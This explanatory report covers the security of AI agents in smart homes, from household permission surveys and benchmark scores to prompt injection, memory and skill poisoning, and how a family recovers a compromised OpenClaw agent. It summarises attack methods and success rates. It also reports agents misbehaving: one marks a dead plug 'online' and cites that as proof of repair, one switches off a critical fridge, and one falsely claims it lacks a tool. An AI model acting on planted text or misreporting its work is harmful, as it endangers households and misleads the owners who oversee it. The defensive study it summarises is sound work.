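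This is good evidence against treating half of all rules as dangerous, although the participants came from online forums for home automation and may have been more careful than most. It is weak evidence about chains, because Cobb and colleagues assessed each rule separately. They mention two groups that had worked on chains, one that traced which events caused which actions and one that tried to stop hidden chains before they ran.

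Adding an agent can also make an existing rule riskier. Before, a burglar had to come to the house to trigger a rule based on indoor temperature. If the agent controls the heating and reads email, someone in another country can try to trigger that rule by sending a message. Owners should therefore recheck their rules when they connect an agent, starting with those that open, unlock or disarm something.

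### Who in the household may use what?

Most homes have several users, and they shouldn't all have the same permissions. In a survey by He and colleagues, 425 people in the United States each considered one of 22 smart-home functions and said whether six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never: a spouse, a teenager, a child of about eight, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

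Averaged over all functions, 93.5% of participants would always give their spouse access, and 0.7% would always give it to their neighbour. For the young child, 69.4% chose "never". Participants also distinguished between functions of the same device. Averaged over the six people they were asked about, 32.5% of answers were "never" for playing music on a voice assistant, and 59.7% were "never" for ordering things online with it.

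The most sensitive function was deleting a door lock's history. On average, 76.8% of respondents would never allow it, and only 68.4% would always allow even their spouse to do it. An agent shouldn't have this function, since the history may be the only record of what the agent did to the lock.

The figures for single functions are rough because only about 19 people answered for each. Participants were also responding to imagined situations, and some had never used such devices. But the larger differences are clear enough to show that one permission per device doesn't match what people want.

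Simple default settings don't fully match people's preferences. Based on participants' answers, He and colleagues suggest that visitors should never control locks, doors or cameras. Yet two-thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer the door remotely. Participants were also more willing to show live video to a babysitter than to a visiting relative, because a babysitter might need it to look after a child.

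A shared agent can undo all these distinctions. In openHAB, an assistant has the permissions of the user whose token it holds. If a parent connects it, an eight-year-old who talks to it can use the parent's permissions, unless the agent reliably recognises who is speaking. The problem comes partly from smart-home technology itself, which *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes as often poorly designed for several users and sometimes lacking basic access control.

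openHAB's documentation suggests creating a separate user with limited permissions for the assistant. A family could go further and have two agents, one in the kitchen that controls lights and music for everyone, and another on a parent's phone that can do more.

### What today's interfaces let an agent do

The way an agent connects to a home largely determines how precisely its owner can limit it.

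| Connection | What the owner can restrict | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant's list of exposed devices | Each device or sensor, but not individual commands | Operate anything on the list at any time |
| Home Assistant with administrator access | Whole sets of tools, or all changes | Perform any action in the hub and read its full history |
| openHAB's MCP server | The user account's permissions, plus separate settings for logs, scripts and full access | Operate devices and create lasting rules; with scripts allowed, run programs on the hub |
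| A phone agent that uses device makers' apps | Only what the maker's account types allow | Do almost anything the signed-in user could do by tapping |

When Home Assistant (2024) first let language models control a home, its built-in interface gave them access only to the devices the owner had exposed to the voice assistant. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* recommends exposing as few devices as possible and says that no device is exposed until the owner adds it.

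Two users on the project's forum reported otherwise. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, expected neither of two door locks to be on the list but found one there. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* mentions more than 300 items exposed by default. These are single reports and may concern older versions, but they are a good reason to check the list before connecting an agent.

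Owners who want to allow some commands but not others can use scripts, which are sequences of actions they write themselves. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that an exposed script becomes a tool the model can call directly. An owner could expose a script that locks the front door, but not the lock itself, so that the agent can lock the door but not unlock it. An owner could also give the agent a way to unlock the door by accident, by exposing a "good morning" script that includes that action.

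**Administrator access.** Home Assistant's official connection for outside AI programs now gives them access to more tools. In May 2026 it used the same interface as the voice assistant, and owners who wanted more could install ha-mcp, a community-made server that SmartHomeScene describes as going significantly further. By November, new official connections offered every set of tools by default, including sets that other modules add later, so the agent's permissions can grow without the owner deciding to expand them. Connections from before the change keep their narrower settings.

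Owners can still choose narrow access. Home Assistant provides a separate address for device control alone, which covers only exposed devices and doesn't need an administrator account. The read-only setting has no effect at that address, so an owner who wants to let an agent see the exposed devices but not operate them has to use the main address, select only the device tools and then turn on read-only.

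Claude also asks for permission before it uses one of these tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. This can stop a bad command if the user reads the request, but the check is in Claude's app, so another program with the same access to the hub doesn't have to ask.

Some agents control devices by operating the makers' apps through a phone's screen, as one did in Zhan and colleagues' test home. The app can't easily distinguish the agent's taps from the owner's, so a hijacked agent might change a lock's code or invite a new user. The agent may also be able to open other apps on the phone, including the one that receives login codes by text message. The hub's rules don't apply to the agent's commands because they go through the maker's cloud.

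Often the best available way to limit an agent is to give it a restricted account. In 2018, He and colleagues found that August's smart lock had separate guest and owner access, and that Apple's HomeKit could restrict a person to viewing devices or to using them only while at home. Kwikset's lock could grant access for a limited time, but Nest's thermostat gave additional users either full control or none. These products have probably changed since, but an owner can still check for restricted access options before signing an agent in.

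### What narrow access costs

Many people install an agent for jobs that require more than access to a few lights. In openHAB's example, a user asks why the evening lights didn't come on last night, and the agent has to read the hub's logs to answer. Another user might want the porch light to come on every day at sunset, which requires permission to create a rule.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's restricted interface because they wanted agents that could recover from failed automations, power cuts and lost connections. The benefit was modest, as no model scored above 49% on their test of such failures, although stronger models are now available.

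The developers limited their agents' access. They wrote each tool themselves, left out the operating system and network settings, and used a temporary token that an authorised user could revoke at any time. In an informal test, they asked an agent for information from the restricted areas. The agent tried to get this information with its other tools and failed.

This protection depended on the agent lacking certain tools, since its token was meant to represent a privileged user. It may not work for a general-purpose agent that can run its own code and read the token, because such an agent could send the hub requests that its tools don't support. In that case, a token from an account with few permissions is safer because the hub enforces the limits.

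openHAB has tried to balance the two needs by making some permissions optional. Full access, scripts and logs each have their own setting, all off by default. But creating rules needs none of these settings, and a rule that a misled agent has created keeps running after the conversation ends.

Letting the agent read logs is risky because they may contain text from strangers that misleads it. Home Assistant's read-only setting stops an agent from changing anything, but the agent can still read the home's history, learn when the house is usually empty, and reveal this if it can also send messages.

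Temporary access avoids some of the drawbacks. An owner can turn on logs or full access to fix a problem, then turn them off the same evening. openHAB does something similar when an assistant asks for more detailed logs. The hub returns to normal logging after 30 minutes unless the assistant requests a different period. The agent's permissions should also expire automatically, because someone who has just fixed the heating may well forget to remove them.

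### Can permissions depend on the situation?

People surveyed by He and colleagues often wanted permissions to depend on the situation. On average across the functions, 78% said that a user's age should matter. For live video, 81% said the camera's location should matter, and 68% wanted the time of day to affect who could play music. About half would consider how somebody had used the device recently, withdrawing permission after misuse or extending it to someone who had been responsible.

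An agent's permissions could work the same way. It might be allowed to unlock the door only while the owner's phone is nearby, or to change the heating only within a few degrees. Establishing the situation reliably is difficult, because a stranger can easily change some of the information the system might rely on, such as the owner's calendar, though not the hub's own clock.

Recent attempts have used different signs that a command is legitimate, with mixed results:

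- In 2025, Google's Gemini relied on the owner's apparent agreement, which the SafeBreach researcher managed to obtain by deception.
- In 2026, Xu and colleagues relied on the names in the user's request. This stopped every attack in their tests, none of which involved home devices, but made the agents less useful.
- Also in 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez limited access by time through their temporary token. They didn't test whether this reduced attacks. An attacker who misleads the agent while the token is valid has the same access as before.

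Gemini's check was easier to bypass because it relied on a conversation that an attacker could influence. Xu and colleagues used the owner's request before the agent had read anything from outside, so a stranger could not change it. A PIN for a lock has the same advantage if the owner enters it directly in the hub's app and the agent never sees it.

Strict conditions will sometimes block a legitimate request. An agent that can't unlock the door after midnight can't let in an ambulance crew at 2 a.m., so the household needs another way to open the door, such as a keypad or a key left with a neighbour.

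## What can go wrong when nobody is attacking?

Even with well-chosen permissions and no attacker, an agent can make four kinds of mistake:

- It operates the wrong device. A child says "turn off the air conditioner in my room", and the agent turns off the one in the parents' bedroom.
- It carries out an impossible request on some other device. Someone wants the kitchen heat pump on, the kitchen has none, and the agent starts the one in the living room.
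- It gives a correct command at a dangerous time. The owner asked for the oven to come on at six but is stuck at work, so the oven heats up in an empty house.
- It reports a success that didn't happen. The agent confirms that the heating will come on at five, but the thermostat has lost its connection.

Each of these commands is valid, so the hub accepts it.

### Requests that are partly impossible

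Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, built a test for the first two kinds of mistake. It has more than 170,000 requests, which GPT-3.5 put into everyday language, for 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. A request is invalid if the device or function it names doesn't exist. The requests come in five types:

- one valid command
- one invalid command
- several valid commands
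- several invalid commands
- a mixture of valid and invalid commands

A mixed request might be "dim the bedroom light, close the curtains and start the air purifier in the storeroom", in a home whose storeroom has no purifier. The model should do the first two things and refuse the third. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got only 38.5% of mixed requests completely right, even when given four worked examples.

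Much of the difficulty comes from length. Mixed requests contained 6.2 commands on average, compared with 3.0 for requests with several valid commands, and one mistake made the whole request count as a failure. o3-mini scored 85.6% on F1, which gives credit for each correct command and deducts for wrong or missing ones. A model that got each command right at that rate would complete six in a row about 39% of the time, almost exactly o3-mini's actual success rate on mixed requests.

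Many weaker models did even worse when every command was invalid. GPT-4o got none of those requests right without examples and 62% right with examples, though the test included only 97 such requests.

These scores are out of date, since all the models date from early 2025 or before. They also partly measure whether a model formats its output correctly. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved formatting mistakes, such as unwanted quotation marks.

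### Does it help if the agent checks its own work?

In their study of agents inside Home Assistant, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez returned to the mixed requests and used a random sample of 250 to test gpt-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1, a Grok 4 model, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, each with four strategies. To test how agents cope when something in the home breaks, they also had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 failure-recovery cases, which they checked by hand. The cases cover ten kinds of problems, including power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and updates that have to be undone.

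| Strategy | How the model works | Mixed requests, average F1 | Failure recovery, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Answers once | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| Optimised | Answers once, with instructions that software has improved using training examples | 73.4% | 43.2% |
| ReAct | Reasons, acts and looks at the result, in a loop | 68.3% | 43.5% |
| Reflexion | Works in the same loop and keeps notes on its mistakes | 67.9% | 42.3% |

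On mixed requests, better instructions helped five of the six models and made no difference to the other. The loops helped only Grok, which also had the highest F1 score, 89.9% with optimised instructions. Most of these differences are smaller than the study's error margin of 6.2 points. F1 also overstates how often a model gets a whole request right. If errors were spread evenly, a model scoring 89.9% would get something wrong in about half of all six-part requests.

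The researchers conclude that the loops are better than a single answer for recovering from failures. Their figures don't really support this, since the averages for the four strategies are within about a point of each other and each result has a margin of error between 5 and 10 points. They used half of the 50 cases for training and scored the other 25.

The live installation contained dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light. The researchers sensibly left out critical devices, so the study can't show how often an agent would switch off something people depend on.

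### When the home doesn't have the device

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested models using the device lists of two real Home Assistant installations, one in a household and one in an office. Some requests named a device that only the other building had. The instructions prohibited substituting another device and included the example of a missing television.

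Small models failed in opposite ways. Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87% of the 39 impossible requests. Qwen3.5 0.8B acted on none of them, but it also ignored all the possible requests. Larger models did much better. Across all 116 device requests, possible and impossible, Gemma 4 12B, which can run on local hardware, was right 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 99%.

The same mistake occurred in a hobbyist's small trial. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer. He gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, the model produced a command to switch it on. No light came on, because he hadn't connected the model to anything. The trial had six prompts, too few to estimate how often this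 happens.

Saxton concludes that something outside the model should check each command against the list of real devices, as the code in SmartIntent does. This check would have stopped the garage command, but not most of the errors Kasnesis and colleagues saw. The models they tested issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests, and 53 of those named a device that existed in the building.

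Even the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5, acted on an impossible request in a live installation. Someone asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened, but the door had no sensor. With Sonnet handling every step, the system switched on every light in the house. Two cheaper set-ups that used local models for some or all steps replied that there was no door sensor. This was one case out of 46, and a single person judged the results, but Sonnet had never acted on an impossible request in the earlier tests.

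### Timing, and success that nobody checks

Requests about the future are harder for agents than direct commands. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that can speed up time, so researchers can see the result of a scheduled command without waiting. Its 600 test cases include "turn off the lights in ten minutes" and requests to make a dishwasher and a washing machine finish at the same time. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Its automation tasks require the agent to set lasting rules, such as turning on the hall lights whenever a sensor detects motion.

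| Test | Model | Direct commands | Scheduling or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimuHome | GPT-5.1 | 86% | 60% at a set time; 56% when two devices must be coordinated |
| SMH-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 64% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 69% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 49% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now. But the gap between the two columns has a cause that may also affect newer models. An agent that gives an incorrect direct command gets an error message and can try again. In SimuHome, agents had corrected at least one such error in more than 40% of the direct commands they completed. When an agent schedules a command, it learns only that the schedule exists. If the command later fails, the agent receives no error, and it has already told the owner that everything is arranged.

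Asking the agent to check afterwards helped little. GPT-4.1 repaired at most 18.5% of its failed schedules when one device had to wait for another to finish, and none when two devices had to be coordinated. The model was bad at noticing failures but could often fix them, repairing between 55% and 67% when the system told it that the commands had failed.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), who also tested the mixed requests, simulated power cuts in a running Home Assistant system and asked nine models to restore the home in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. In one case, the television's smart plug failed to reconnect. The agent, running on gpt-5-mini, published an MQTT message that marked the plug as "online", then read that status back as proof that the repair had worked. As a result, Home Assistant showed the disconnected plug as available. This hardly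 matters for a television, but a false status for a medical device or camera would mislead any automation that relied on it.

An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence, and so is a status the agent can change. A reading from something it can't write to, such as a separate power meter, would be better.

### The right command at the wrong moment

This second study did include critical devices, all simulated, such as water heaters and machines that help people breathe at night. In one run, an agent using gpt-oss-20b turned off the fridge to save power, although the fridge was labelled critical. The command was valid and would have been harmless for an hour on an ordinary day, but in a long power cut it could have spoiled the food.

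The researchers also used software to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their scores. Six of the nine models then saved more of the electric car's battery but supplied less power to critical devices. With Qwen3.8-27B, the share of critical demand the home met fell from 84% to 62%. An owner who checked only the battery level would have thought the agent had improved.

An agent could avoid some of these mistakes if it noticed that the home was in an unsafe state. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 simulated samples, half normal and half with a problem, such as a door left unlocked while everyone is out or a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Given a snapshot of the home, GPT-5 noticed 69% of the problems and raised false alarms for 5.5% of the normal homes. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 85% but raised false alarms for 30%, and Claude Sonnet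 4.5 noticed 74% and raised false alarms for 42%. All three did worse when they had to follow events over time, and GPT-5 missed about half of the problems in that test.

Real homes are normal far more than half the time, so false alarms are a bigger nuisance than these figures suggest. If one snapshot in a hundred showed a real problem, GPT-5 would raise about eight false alarms for each problem it found. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because Zou and colleagues used it to write some of the normal samples.

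Fixed rules are more predictable, but someone has to write them correctly. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) lists safety rules for a simulated home both in words and as formulas. As worded, one rule requires the heater to be off when the home is warm and nobody is in, but its formula requires the heater to be off when either condition is true. An agent that obeyed the formula would leave an empty house unheated during a frost, and the pipes could freeze.

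### Residents who want different things

Two residents can make reasonable requests that conflict, such as when one asks for 23 degrees and the other asks for 19 ten minutes later. An agent that always follows the latest request will change the heating back and forth all evening, and one that remembers only its main user will ignore everybody else.

Researchers have studied parts of this problem, but there seem to be no published success rates for how agents handle direct conflicts between people in a home. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated households of three people with different temperature preferences. The assistant had to work out whose preference applied to a short command, which is easier than deciding between two people who disagree. Zhang and colleagues included conflicting occupants in one of their 19 scenarios, and counted the agent as correct if it either asked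 or did nothing.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests direct conflicts between users, but in a shared workspace where each user has a level of authority and the agent must obey the highest. That rule suits an office with a manager. In a home, it might settle a dispute between a parent and a young child, but between two partners it would let whoever set up the agent overrule the other. *MAP* (2025) instead uses several cooperating agents that try to reconcile people's wishes and recall what each person has said before, though some requests still have to be dropped.

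Clashes between automation rules are easier to handle, because software can look for them before they happen. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model explains in plain words why two rules conflict and proposes a repair. The system makes the change only after the user approves it, then scans the rules again. If different residents wrote the two rules, they still need to agree on which one to change.

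### Which mistakes would a better model avoid?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes when they already have the necessary information. In the power-cut study, agents using the same home and tools repaired between 20% of faults (gpt-5-nano) and 96% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). In SimuHome, some requests contained impossible times, such as a deadline that a running appliance couldn't meet. GPT-4.1 correctly handled 12% of the simplest of these requests, and GPT-5.1 handled all of them. But GPT-5.1 often took more than a minute and a half to complete a scheduling request.

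A model cannot work out a preference it has never been given. Shan and colleagues gave ten models commands such as "take care of the air conditioner tonight". Without the household's earlier conversations, none of the models chose the intended setting more than 2.3% of the time, and model size made almost no difference. With those conversations, GPT-4o was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% for commands that spelled everything out. Access to the conversations closed most of the gap, and a better model might close some of the rest.

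The meaning of "turn that off" or "my room" depends on where someone is pointing or who is speaking. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models requests like these, along with pictures and sound from the room. The models did well when the speaker named the device, but much worse when it had to be identified from a gesture, a noise or a voice. Extra tools for recognising speakers and pointing generally helped. A text-only assistant doesn't receive these clues, so it has to ask what the user means.

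Owners can't always easily tell which kind of problem they are facing. In the power-cut study, gpt-oss-120b reported that it couldn't charge the car because it had no suitable tool, although the tool was on its list. An owner who believed this might have given the agent wider permissions than it needed.

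## What stays behind after an agent has been compromised?

An attack on an agent can leave a foothold, which is anything that lets the attacker's influence continue, such as a line in the agent's instructions, a false memory, a scheduled task or a copied access token. Undoing the agent's actions is then not enough, as it would be if the agent had turned off the wrong heater by mistake. Restarting the agent removes almost none of these footholds, because developers designed such agents to carry on after a restart. Starting a new conversation or switching to a different model doesn't remove them either. The owner has to find and delete each one where it is stored.

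### What a continuously running agent keeps

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenClaw makes up for this by adding ordinary text files to the model's input. Its default instructions tell the agent that it is "a fresh instance each session" and that "continuity lives in these files". *Agent workspace*, OpenClaw's guide to the folder where the agent works, lists separate start-up files for operating rules, personality and limits, and facts about the owner.

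| What the agent keeps | Who can write it | When it takes effect again | Does a restart, new session or new model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The owner, and anyone whose text the agent reads | At every later turn | A new session does, unless the agent has saved parts to memory |
| Start-up instruction files | The owner, the agent, a skill's scripts | At the start of every session | No |
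| Long-term memory | The owner, the agent, a skill's scripts | At the start of a private session, or when the agent searches its notes | No |
| Scheduled tasks | The owner, and the agent with the owner's consent | At the set time | No |
| Installed skills | The owner, or any program that can write to the skills folders | When a task calls for the skill | No |
| Access tokens | The service that issues them | Whenever somebody uses them, including a thief | No |
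| Automations in the hub | Any person or agent with permission | When the trigger occurs, even if the agent is off | No |

The agent can rewrite its own start-up files. Under the default instructions, it should tell the user when it changes the file that defines its personality, but a misled model may not comply. Switching models doesn't help. The model is a separate setting, according to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, so the new model receives the same files.

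Scheduled tasks are stored in a database, and the gateway starts them even if nobody opens a conversation. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent should describe a new task in plain words and wait for the owner to confirm it. The page describes this procedure as guidance for the model, so the owner's protection depends on which tools the software allows and which approvals it requires.

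An attacker can also keep a foothold through the agent's settings. OpenClaw had a guard to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but it relied on a hand-maintained list that was missing some newer settings. The OSV security advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* reports that a misled model with access to the gateway tool could make lasting changes to how commands run or where credentials go. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, where a malicious project could add settings that ran commands before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project.

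Automations left in the hub are the easiest to overlook. If a compromised agent writes a rule that unlocks the back door every Thursday, the hub will keep running that rule even after the owner uninstalls the agent.

### How stored text becomes an action

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe this kind of attack as three events. First, an agent saves text influenced by an outsider to a file or other lasting store, which they call a carrier. Later, software loads the carrier into the model's input. The model then takes a risky action because of that text.

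An agent can save an attacker's instruction in its notes and act on it weeks later, and each step may look normal. For example, an agent might read an email about a weekly delivery and note that the back door should be open at eleven on Thursdays. Saving notes about the household and reading them later are both part of its job. Checking each command separately would probably not reveal the problem, because the agent has permission for all of them.

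Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for carriers. It found 31 in three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. The frameworks load 26 of the carriers into the user's message to the model and five into its background instructions. The models obeyed text in the user's message more often, probably because they treat it as a direct request. The paper doesn't give the rates, but the finding suggests that an owner should check the agent's lists of background tasks before the file that defines its personality.

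The researchers then used an account with no special rights to send one message to an agent in each framework. In all three, the agent saved the text, read it again later without human help and passed it to other agents, in chains of three. An agent with few permissions could also get one with more permissions to act for it. Both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, although the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

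Zha and Wang argue that reading is more dangerous than writing for such agents, because reading changes what the model decides. Their test of permissions only partly supports this. When they stopped an agent in one framework from writing files, the attacker's text could still spread through messages but no longer persisted. An owner can therefore keep such text from persisting by removing write access, but the agent then can't save anything it learns.

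### A defence that tracks where text came from

The defence that Zha and Wang propose labels text from outsiders as tainted, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. Ordinary code then applies four rules:

- The agent can't change its start-up files while it is running. The owner updates them by a separate route.
- The model can suggest memories, but only short, structured entries with an expiry date become permanent. The code rejects free-form instructions about what to do in future.
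- The code won't load a tainted file into the model's input while the agent is able to take high-risk actions.
- After reading an email or web page, the agent can still summarise it, but needs approval to send messages or save anything that will load automatically.

These rules blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated in one of the three frameworks, but the researchers didn't test the rules in the other two. They report that normal work continued but give no figures for completed tasks or delays.

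The paper also contains a proof that no outsider's text can complete the three-event sequence under this defence. The proof assumes that the code checks every relevant read and every high-risk action, and that labels survive restarts. Given those assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the rules. Making the assumptions true on a real computer is difficult, because an agent that can run its own programs may be able to read a file without going through the checks.

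A home would also need a different list of high-risk actions. Zha and Wang's list covers ways for an attacker's text to persist, spread or run programs, but doesn't include controlling locks or heaters. Adding these actions would make the agent less convenient. For example, to warm the house before its owner gets home, the agent first reads the calendar. Because the calendar may contain a stranger's invitation, the agent would then have to ask for permission before changing the thermostat.

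### How often do memory and skill attacks succeed?

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with three older models. They collected 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including skills that send email, transfer money or run commands. They hid an instruction in the result of the agent's first tool call and counted the attack as successful if the agent then used the skill the attacker wanted.

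For memory, they tried to make the agent reveal or change a particular entry, with 40 test cases for each task. They confirmed changes by checking the files on the computer. In the table, the first figure is the success rate without added defences, and the second is the rate with the better of the two defences they tried for each task. All of these defences changed the text the model received, for example by marking where outside content began and ended.

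| Model | Used the attacker's chosen skill | Changed a long-term memory | Revealed a long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8%, then 22.0% | 71.5%, then 20.4% | 62.5%, then 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9%, then 20.1% | 66.2%, then 19.0% | 59.1%, then 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7%, then 17.1% | 60.4%, then 17.3% | 54.0%, then 15.2% |

The skill column shows the strongest of five attacks. Long-term memory was easier to attack than the current conversation, where changes succeeded 46% to 57% of the time without defences. In the memory tests, the attacker instructed the agent directly, so these rates apply to someone who can already message it, such as a guest in a shared chat. They don't show how often a stranger's email would succeed.

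Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, used newer models and measured what happens after an attacker has changed the agent's files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a real Gmail account and a payment service in test mode. They planted something in the agent's files in one session, then used another session to ask for one of 12 harmful actions, such as emailing a passport scan to an outsider. They counted the attack as a failure if the agent asked for confirmation.

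| What the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| An altered start-up file | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| A malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| False information | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

Half of the false-information cases planted the information in the memory file, and the other half planted it earlier in the same conversation. Once a false entry was in the memory file, Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action 80% of the time, compared with 40% when the information came from the conversation. A model may rely more on its own notes than on what a person has just told it.

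Opus 4.6 followed malicious written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, but attacks placed in a skill's script succeeded every time. The model usually runs these scripts without reading them, so it has no chance to judge whether the code is harmful.

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural rather than specific to any one model. This is true for scripts, but the choice of model makes a large difference when a start-up file is altered, with success rates ranging from 33% to 85%. The researchers planted their text through the owner's own chat channel, and none of the harmful actions involved home devices.

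They then told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or start-up files. The share of attacks that changed the files fell from 87% to 5% on average. But legitimate updates fell from 100% to about 6%, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted slightly more of the attacks than of the legitimate updates. This protection was only an instruction to the model, but an owner can enforce the same limit through the computer's file permissions. A household whose preferences rarely change may not mind updating the files by hand.

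### False information with no instruction in it

An attacker can sometimes plant a claim in an agent's memory without giving the agent an order. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news or messages. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. The agent could therefore save a claim to memory from a message the owner never saw, and later repeat it as fact.

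Researchers built a copy of a social network for AI agents and filled it with false posts about software security, finance and academic references. In the worst conditions they tested, false posts misled agents 61% of the time within the same session. Agents saved false claims to long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and these claims influenced up to 76% of answers in later sessions. Posts that many other users seemed to agree with were the most persuasive.

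These are the highest rates from a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful background checks from the conversation record, but the researchers say this solves only part of the problem, because the agent still processes outside content in the same context as the owner's requests. In a home, the false claim might be that the cleaner now comes on Fridays, which a filter for suspicious instructions isn't designed to catch.

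### How this differs from malware on a camera or router

Restarting a device removed the original Mirai malware, but only until the botnet infected the device again. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) explains that Hajime, another IoT botnet, also relied on reinfection, while Mozi copied itself into the device's startup folders. Mozi lost its identity and connections when the device was switched off, but it started again by itself and rejoined the botnet.

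Few IoT malware developers seem to have made their malware persistent. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) reports that only 17 of 4,077 malware samples were persistent, 16 through the device's start-up system and one through a scheduled task. The figure counts samples, not infected devices, so a persistent family that spread widely could still matter a great deal.

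An agent's start-up files serve much the same purpose as the folders Mozi used, but the attacker does not have to build a way to persist, because the agent's own software saves the text and loads it again. The agent can also be reinfected if a malicious invitation stays in the calendar, since the agent may read it again after its owner has cleaned up the memory.

The larger difference is what the owner has to look for. Antivirus software mostly recognises known malicious code or suspicious program behaviour. A line in an agent's memory such as "The back door may be unlocked for deliveries on Thursdays" is neither, and it could be the owner's instruction. A technician can also compare a camera's software with the maker's official version or reinstall it, but no company has a clean copy of what an agent has learned about one family.

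VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a real skill called "devinism", which presented itself as a harmless experiment in spreading ideas. Its installer added reminders to two of OpenClaw's start-up files, and those lines might remain after the skill is deleted. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, calls this a "cognitive rootkit", after the rootkits that hide malware deep inside a computer.

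VirusTotal also found a finance skill that no antivirus program flagged, because the package contained almost no code. Its written instructions told users to download and run malware from elsewhere. The company now has a language model read each skill and summarise what it does. By early February 2026, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,000 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. This method can catch suspicious instructions in a skill, but it can't check facts about a particular family, such as whether they have a delivery on Thursdays.

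### Recovery in one home

Suppose a family runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini. The agent reads their email and calendar and controls their smart-home devices through Home Assistant, including the lock on the back door. The lock's history shows that the agent unlocked the door at eleven on Thursday. When the father asks why, the agent says it was for the usual weekly delivery, but the family has no weekly delivery.

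OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises owners to stop the gateway, limit who can reach it, replace credentials and then review logs, transcripts and settings. The list leaves out memory, start-up files and scheduled tasks. There seems to be no published test of a full recovery in a home, so the steps below combine OpenClaw's advice with the findings above.

1. **Stop the agent and keep the house running.** The family closes the gateway but leaves the Mac mini on, because a restart could erase OpenClaw's logs from the temporary folder. They lock the door by hand and disable the agent's account in Home Assistant. The hub can continue to run the heating, but they pause any rule that opens, unlocks or disarms something.

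2. **Save the evidence.** They copy the logs, transcripts, settings and the agent's whole folder to a separate drive. OpenClaw's incident guide points to individual transcript files, while its guide to the agent's folder says that current transcripts are in a database, so they copy both. They don't ask the agent to investigate itself, since it would read the suspect files again.

3. **Revoke access from another device.** They cancel the agent's Home Assistant token and replace the gateway password, the keys for the model provider and the credentials for email and chat. They also check each lock or camera maker's app for users they don't recognise. An advisory from April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026), explains why they closed the gateway first: in affected versions of OpenClaw, replacing a device's token didn't end connections that were already open.

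4. **Compare the files with a clean copy.** OpenClaw recommends keeping the agent's folder in a private Git repository, which stores earlier versions of each file. The family finds that the line about deliveries first appeared on 12 November. The transcript from that day shows that the agent had just read an email from an unknown sender. If the agent had permission to change the repository, they need a copy it couldn't reach, such as an offline backup.

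5. **Check what the repository doesn't contain.** Settings, credentials, scheduled tasks and some skills are stored outside the agent's folder. The family has to include disabled tasks when they look through the schedule, because OpenClaw hides those from its normal list. In Home Assistant, they look for automations, scripts, users and tokens that nobody remembers creating, and they compare the automations with a backup from before 12 November.

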